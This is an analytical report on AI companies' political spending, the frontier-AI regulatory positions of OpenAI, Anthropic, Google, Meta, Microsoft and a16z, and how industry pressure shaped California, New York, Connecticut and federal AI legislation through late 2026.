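*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that AI groups had raised $107 million for federal races but spent only $55.5 million. The most useful figure for what AI groups actually spent on federal candidates is $79 million. It excludes state elections, for which Meta alone had set aside $65 million.

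Even for one candidate, Graham, the figures for AI spending vary. White gives nearly $4.1 million, Rouhandeh gives $4.5 million, and Stan gives $4.8 million. They may have used different cut-off dates or counted different groups.

### The crypto precedent

Both AI networks followed the cryptocurrency industry's example from 2024. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large fund and used it to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation and support friendly candidates in both parties. Crypto groups spent about $133 million on 67 seats that year. The largest share, $40 million, went on the Ohio Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat and cited a 91% win rate.

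In 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a law on dollar-linked digital tokens that was one of the crypto industry's top priorities. It is hard to know how much the industry's campaign spending contributed to the law. Trump supported the industry himself, and Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending, since Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in the same election.

In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, more than it had spent against him in the same state in 2024, and he won. His opponent and the national mood had both changed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the result makes the claim that industry spending defeated him in 2024 much less convincing.

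A Fairshake spokesman could point to wins in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to supporting candidates who lost.

Division was also a bigger problem for the AI industry than for crypto, whose donors mostly wanted the same laws. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions working against each other.

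### Seats, fear and access

In October 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results support him if the aim was to win close races, but they don't measure how many votes the money changed. A losing candidate might have lost by more without it, and a winner in a safe seat would have won anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing candidates who received AI money with similar candidates, from the same party and in the same year, who did not. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, runs a tracker that marks a goal as "achieved" when a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses. By that standard Leading the Future succeeded against Bores, even though Lasher had co-sponsored the same act.

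Super PACs can also influence legislators they never attack. A state senator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill, and no election result would show it. White thinks that much of crypto's leverage in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that Fairshake's losses have weakened it. Bores's near-victory may also have reassured legislators who want to regulate AI. Sledge noticed general election candidates trying to present themselves as the stronger supporter of AI safety, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared the industry. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from the legislature, such as sponsors who dropped a bill or changed their vote after a threat.

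Access is a more plausible reason for spending on candidates who are certain to win. AI or crypto super PACs spent money in 171 contests, and 105 of these were safe, though the safe contests received only 18% of the total. White sees spending on safe contests as a way to buy or reward loyalty and to improve a win rate. Sledge points out that a few allies in Congress can be enough, because blocking a bill may take fewer of them than passing one.

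Direct donations to candidates also fit this explanation. Citation Needed lists about $109,000 from AI companies and executives for the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, and $104,000 for the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries. Both hold safe seats. Few people agree with both men, so political agreement alone probably doesn't explain the donations.

It is still unclear how much extra access this money buys. AI companies can already get meetings without it. The six companies in the lobbying table had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Officials' diaries would help settle this if they showed that donors got more meetings than comparable companies that gave nothing. Lobbying filings cannot show this because they do not name the officials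 lobbyists met.

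## What rules do AI developers ask for, and how would they gain or lose?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) all accept some federal role in overseeing powerful AI models. They disagree about whether a public body should be able to stop a release, who should write the safety standards, and how to treat open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Each position suits the company's business in some way. How much that matters depends on which companies the rule would burden and which would avoid that burden.

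### Checks before a release

| Company | Who would check a powerful model | Could they stop its release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, the federal testing centre, plus yearly private audits | No |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, whose work an agency reviews | Yes, under the options it offers |
| Google | An industry-funded regulator, plus yearly private audits | Not spelled out |
| Meta | Officials with access during development, plus a Meta board | Meta opposes rules that delay releases |
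| Microsoft | The government, under clear rules | It backed one emergency withdrawal |
| a16z | A federal office that tests for dangerous capabilities | It proposes no such power |

OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology later examined it. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not require them, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

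Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, goes further. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish their own verdict on it. An agency could fine a developer, bar further releases until the developer corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To limit abuse of this power, Anthropic suggests letting the agency act only on listed violations, and perhaps only through a court.

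Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. At first, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to their findings before they finished the report, which would then go to the regulator in confidence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

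Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Instead of delaying releases, he would let regulators see models earlier in development, according to *Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that frontier models need assessment before release (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He supported the government's use of export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model in June, but complained that the government had no better tool and that companies cannot plan without clear rules.

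a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* mostly targets harmful uses of AI. Developers would disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and its licence terms. None of this would tell a reader whether the model could help someone build a weapon, which a16z leaves to the federal testing office.

### Positions that have changed

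In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, asked that month for licences covering the models and the data centres that run them. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a Senate framework in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes* reports that the framework included licensing for high-risk uses.

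OpenAI now opposes letting CAISI approve or block a release, the part of licensing that could have hurt it most. Its leaders have since suggested that developers agree on limits on their models' capabilities, which is a different mechanism from licensing.

Anthropic moved toward asking for stricter rules. In July 2025, it asked only for transparency from the largest developers (*The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, 2025). It warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods go out of date within months (Axios, *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework*, 2025). By June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to "go beyond transparency" to binding rules, Quartz (2026) reports. In November, he also called for a power to block training.

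The venture capital firm a16z also softened its position. In April 2025 it argued that transparency mandates were unconstitutional and especially harmful to start-ups, according to Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). But it later proposed the short list of disclosures.

More capable models may be one reason for these changes, but the companies' circumstances also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that Anthropic published its framework while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, preparing to sell shares and watching Congress negotiate over preemption.

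### Liability and state law

OpenAI has supported limits on AI developers' liability. In March 2025, it suggested that companies submitting models for voluntary federal review could receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April 2026, it supported an Illinois bill limiting lawsuits over catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would qualify if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. A developer that published its reports could therefore have avoided liability for a catastrophe caused by its carelessness.

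In its blueprint two months later, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors", a wording that leaves room for conditional ones. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI has since hired, proposed a conditional safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could choose to be certified by government-supervised private bodies, and in return victims could not sue them over customers' misuse of their models.

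Anthropic would not give developers immunity for complying with federal rules. a16z would also keep ordinary lawsuits, but it wants judges in negligence cases to consider a company's good-faith precautions and size.

Positions on preemption differ mainly in timing and scope. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Until then, its chief global affairs officer wants states to copy one another's laws and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The Institute for Security and Technology warned that state protections could disappear before federal ones worked, because Congress can preempt state laws quickly, while the tests and qualified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on would take years to develop.

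Anthropic's condition more directly addresses the danger that a weak federal law would displace stronger state laws. It opposes preemption unless the federal law at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it would accept preemption only for the specific functions Congress takes over. a16z wants Congress to govern how companies develop models and states to police harmful uses. That division could displace a state's safety law even if the federal duties replacing it were weak.

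Google wants the federal government to lead on matters of national security. Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Business Software Alliance, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026). The alliance wants federal law to preempt state AI laws one issue at a time, and BSA (2026) gives frontier safety as an example of where Congress could start.

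### Open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. The State of AI noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline.

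Amodei denied wanting a ban, and Anthropic asked for rigorous testing before release. The company worries that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years to roll out. This argument is stronger for open weights than for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

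Both sides have clear commercial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on free competitors. Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. As Fortune (2025) explains, Meta does not depend on selling access, so it loses less by giving a model away. Even so, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a year in which Meta mixed open and proprietary releases before returning to open weights in August.

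### Six questions about a proposed rule

A conflict-of-interest analysis compares what a rule would do for the public with what it would do for the company proposing it. Six questions cover most of the second part:

1. Who bears the cost? Delay and legal risk count as well as fees.
2. Who is exempt, and who could change the exemption later?
3. Who writes the standard that companies must meet?
4. What would the company's rivals lose?
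5. What does the company already do? A duty to continue costs it little.
6. Has it ever backed a rule that hurts it, in private as well as in public, when the rule had a real chance of passing?

Anthropic's framework does fairly well on the first three. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic is far above the revenue threshold, with revenue running at $65 billion a year in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A government agency would review the thresholds every year, and evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. Smaller companies could lose their exemption, though, because Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

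The fourth and fifth answers are less comfortable for Anthropic. Open-weight developers would find it almost impossible to carry out an order to restrict a model already in use, so a rule allowing such orders could hurt them more than Anthropic. And when California's transparency law, SB 53, took effect, Anthropic described it as formalising what responsible labs already did. Such a law requires little change from Anthropic, although it also prevents the company from quietly dropping those practices when competition gets tougher.

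Anthropic supports fines that rise with global revenue and a power that could block its own products. Both could hurt Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google would face them too, so Anthropic might be no worse off relative to its largest competitors. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than those competitors would be stronger evidence that it isn't acting out of self-interest.

For Google, the third question matters most. Industry representatives on the board would help write the standards for their own companies, and confidential audit reports would keep outsiders from judging the result. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and hire people who understand the technology. That is a good reason for industry funding, but not for keeping the audits from the public.

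One of OpenAI's requests does poorly on the fifth question. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and OpenAI had signed both. But its support for compulsory audits in Illinois counts in its favour, and Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a frequent critic, was pleasantly surprised by it.

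### How an exemption changes the arithmetic

Suppose a rule imposes a fixed cost of $20 million a year on every developer it covers. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% |
| Growing | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small | $100 million | 20% | nothing |

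Without the exemption, the rule could drive the small company out of business while barely affecting the large one, which is what David Sacks means by capture. With the exemption, only the large company pays, so the rule slightly favours the newcomer, though the safety duties might be identical in both versions.

Even with the exemption, the growing company faces a sudden bill when it crosses the threshold, and might hold back its sales or sell itself to a larger rival to avoid it. Phasing in the charge would help. A start-up that builds its product on the large company's model could also pay indirectly if the large company raised its prices. Ball noted in his framework that a fixed threshold based on computing power gradually covers smaller developers that lawmakers never had in mind, because the computing power used at today's frontier soon becomes ordinary.

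The result also depends on the cost being fixed. If testing costs rose in proportion to sales, they would take the same share of every company's revenue, and the small company's complaint would mostly disappear. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore be able to estimate the fixed cost and say who would pay it.

### Is safety advocacy self-serving?

In October 2025, well before the argument over Amodei's November plan, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

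The dispute resumed in August 2026. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic wanted rules that would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Amodei replied to Baker in a long post that said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support his claim about start-ups, but they are weaker evidence against the complaint about open models, because a large open-weight developer would not be exempt. Sacks then wrote that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would leave models waiting in queues and handicap the United States against China.

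Kahn sided with Amodei and compared AI to restaurants. Food safety rules probably favour big chains, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. The AI market therefore has fewer competitors, and losing one would reduce competition more.

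Anthropic's warnings also hurt its business. Baker blamed Amodei for feeding public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres that Anthropic needs. That counts against the idea that the warnings are simply a business tactic. But a company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also telling customers that the product is powerful.

Other critics think talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from present harms. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, criticises how Google's plan defines harm. The plan reserves its new regulator for dangers such as cyberattacks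 and weapons and leaves most everyday uses to existing law, although it asks for new federal protections for children who use chatbots.

Experiments give little support to the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Legislators may behave differently, because a committee that spends its year on biological weapons has less time to address discrimination in hiring.

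### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered a way to think about such mixed motives. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help.

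Yandle's account is most useful for examining the details of a rule. Campaigners tend to care whether a rule passes, while those who profit from it care a great deal about its form. A standard example is the American requirement in the 1970s that new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the east wanted scrubbers in particular, because a simple limit on emissions would have let power stations switch to cleaner western coal.

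In AI, people who fear a catastrophe could be the Baptists, who support a rule on principle, and closed-model companies the bootleggers, who profit from it. The campaign against restrictions on open weights fits the pattern just as well, with researchers who value scientific openness as the Baptists and Nvidia, which sells chips, as the bootlegger. One company can also be both, as Anthropic may be. A practical test is to change the rule so that the company loses its advantage but the public keeps the protection, and see who still supports it. Adding published reports to Google's audit plan would be one such change.

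A company that fails this test may still have a sound argument. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them, but the alarms still save lives. A company's motive matters most when listeners have to take its word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is. It matters much less when outsiders can check the evidence, as independent biologists can with Anthropic's claim that defending against a virus takes longer than making one.

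### Investors, donors and campaign groups

a16z presents itself as the voice of "Little Tech", meaning start-ups. In a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, the firm argues that a patchwork of state laws may burden large platforms but could cripple small companies. The arithmetic of fixed costs supports this. But exempting small companies would solve the same problem, so the argument does not by itself justify overriding state safety laws for large developers. a16z has also invested in OpenAI, and its interests are therefore wider than those of the start-ups it speaks for.

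Donors to AI safety can have financial interests too. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. Both have given heavily to AI safety research and advocacy. Shares in Anthropic would gain value from a rule that weakened its rivals and lose value from one that blocked its models. Donors without shares still want evidence that their grants achieved something, and it is easier to cite a new law than a bad law that never passed.

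Campaign groups need donations, attention and a problem that remains urgent. They also bear none of the compliance costs of the rules they request, so they can easily underestimate those costs. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, acknowledges "a direct stake" in Congress acting. Such disclosures let readers treat a group's claims as skeptically as they would a company's.

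Public First Action, the nonprofit that received at least $20 million from Anthropic, is harder to judge. Anthropic says the group's priorities include opposing preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's own condition, but Anthropic may have chosen a group that already agreed with it. The sixth question, whether Public First Action has ever campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed, is the most useful here.

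## How has industry pressure affected American AI law?

AI companies have helped weaken several state bills and probably helped kill one, but they have not persuaded Congress to override state AI laws. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a company asked in writing for a particular change and lawmakers then made it. Most cases are harder to judge, because governors and legislators had their own reasons for doing what the industry wanted.

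### California's veto and the milder law that followed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for a yearly outside audit.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if lawmakers dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and stopped the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It also replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones, and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener said openly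 that the amendments responded to Anthropic. Anthropic influenced the bill, but this was not necessarily capture, since a new agency might have written bad rules for a technology that few officials understood.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

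Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress joined companies in opposing the bill, as did academics who feared it would harm open-source research. Some of these critics had commercial ties. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote against the bill, had co-founded a start-up with money from a16z. But Elon Musk, who owned an AI company that the bill might have covered, supported it.

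Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it did not cover small models, is hard to accept in full because he later signed a bill with the same limit. SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which he signed in September 2025, also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The two bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, but it omits SB 1047's requirements for an audit and a way to shut a model down.

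Industry opposition is one explanation for the lighter law. Another is the advice of the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto. The group, which had Li as one of its three leaders, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Its advice doesn't fully explain the lighter law, because the group also saw value in outside evaluation. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Trade groups had opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it that September.

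OpenAI had wanted European or federal commitments to count as compliance with state law, and it got a small part of that. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reports.

### New York's amendments and Connecticut's signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders promised to amend it in the new year. Signing a bill on the promise of later amendments is common in the state, but the changes to this one were substantial.

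| | As the legislature passed it | After the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main test of a developer's size | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
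| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New oversight office | None | One in the Department of Financial Services |

Technology companies wanted the first two changes, and trade groups had lobbied against the bill. The super PAC network Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, a month before Hochul signed it. However, Hochul said she wanted New York's law to match California's, so that two leading technology states would share one benchmark. President Trump had also just threatened to penalise states with burdensome AI laws. Industry pressure, the wish to match California and Trump's threat could each have led to the same text.

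Hochul's explanation does not rule out industry influence, because companies had helped shape the California law she was matching. Concessions in one state's law can spread when other states use it as a model. But New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

The industry lost more clearly in Connecticut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont signed the bill anyway, though his opposition had helped stop broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025. But the industry could have won changes between March and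 May, before the legislature settled the text, so the signature alone does not show how much influence it had.

### Two failures in Congress

Fighting bills state by state is expensive, and one federal law could make most of those fights unnecessary. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Trade groups for the largest technology companies supported this moratorium, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it as too blunt.

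In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then tried to save it with a compromise that shortened it to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* treats the vote as proof that the Senate did not want blanket preemption. But the margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

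The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. That helped unite people who agree on little else, including Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, led the amendment to remove it. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a new law protecting musicians from AI imitations, which gave her a local reason to oppose the moratorium.

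Republican leaders tried again that autumn. By 17 November, they were considering putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, but Republican leaders dropped it within weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. ARI was itself part of that campaign, but John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, also called the measure controversial.

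### What the White House could do alone

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain funds left over from a federal broadband programme. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), it also directed the communications regulator to start work on a federal disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal bans on deception override state laws that require changes to AI outputs.

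An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the threat of losing broadband money can sway only a state that wants the money more than its AI law. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Lamont signed SB 5 the following spring. The order may, however, have softened the New York amendments or discouraged legislators from introducing other bills.

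On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the recommendations would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, on the ground that development is "inherently interstate". They would also stop states from penalising developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. The second limit would be valuable to any company that sells access to a model, because customers' misuse is one of its largest legal risks.

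States would have kept their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* notes that the White House preferred existing regulators to a new one for AI. The framework therefore offered developers relief from state rules and required little of them in return. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed it the same day.

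House Democrats responded with a bill that would forbid any federal preemption of state AI laws. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) lists Don Beyer and Ted Lieu among its sponsors, and Brian Schatz introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Neither side had enough votes to prevail. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that preemption would need support from both parties, even with the president, Congress and the courts involved.

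### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a compromise on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, federal law would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, these duties closely resembled those in California, New York and Illinois, and the draft expanded the Illinois audit requirement to two audits a year.

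Few people liked the trade. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said it turned a floor under state AI legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to resist preemption. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The Miami Herald reports that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption would do more harm than the rest would do good.

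Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would require yearly audits and published frameworks from frontier developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Those that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need continuous assessment by a licensed independent body.

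The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that OpenAI has opposed and Anthropic has offered to accept. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Developers would get some protection, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground.

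### How Section 9(b) works

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: public or official disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how a developer manages that risk, and reporting of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the provision's targets.

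Section 9(b) would block a state law requiring developers to report the theft of a model to the state's own emergency agency within a day. It would also block a state licence that depended on passing a catastrophic-risk audit. A state could still punish an employer for using AI to discriminate, require age checks on chatbots or apply its ordinary negligence law to a developer.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | November proposal |
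|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on developers in the three areas | In those areas, laws no more protective than the federal one |
| Time limit | Three years | None in Section 9 | Full text not published |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Blocked | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| A stricter state audit law | Blocked | Blocked | Survives |

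The July version was narrower than the June draft but dropped the time limit, so the states would have regained some powers and permanently lost others. California's training-data law would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

The July text would help developers more than the summary suggests. Section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that stayed below this threshold would have no duties under the bill, and no state could impose new ones on it in the three areas. Officials could also raise the bill's thresholds as technology changed, but not lower them.

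The third concerns timing. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks and complete their first audits. State duties could therefore lapse months before their federal replacements began. Delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty was in force would fix this.

The word "new" could also cause trouble, because a state might argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligation. The sponsors' summary suggests that existing laws are covered, since it lists three of them as targets, but a court might give more weight to the text.

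In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI complained that the July bill had no channel for whistleblowers. The June draft had one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's whistleblower rules might survive, because Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

### The switch to floor preemption

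On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary under which Section 9(b) would become floor preemption, leaving in place state laws that are more protective than the federal act. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, and its wording will matter. A 24-hour state deadline is plainly stricter than a 72-hour federal one, but a court would probably have to decide whether a state audit that is less frequent but more thorough is "more protective".

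The change removes most of preemption's benefit to the industry. A developer that sells everywhere has to satisfy the strictest state, so overriding only the weaker laws saves it little more than some paperwork. Broadband Breakfast also notes that CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, when the preemption was still strong.

The election is the most obvious cause of the switch. Trahan announced it 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, when she no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. But campaign groups had been pressing her on the same point since June, and their advertisements are a form of political pressure, like the industry's lobbying. In the July announcement from Representative Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, had already credited researchers and civil society with improving the first draft.

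### What the new majorities want

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to become law in its present form. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. As of that month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two committees in July. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

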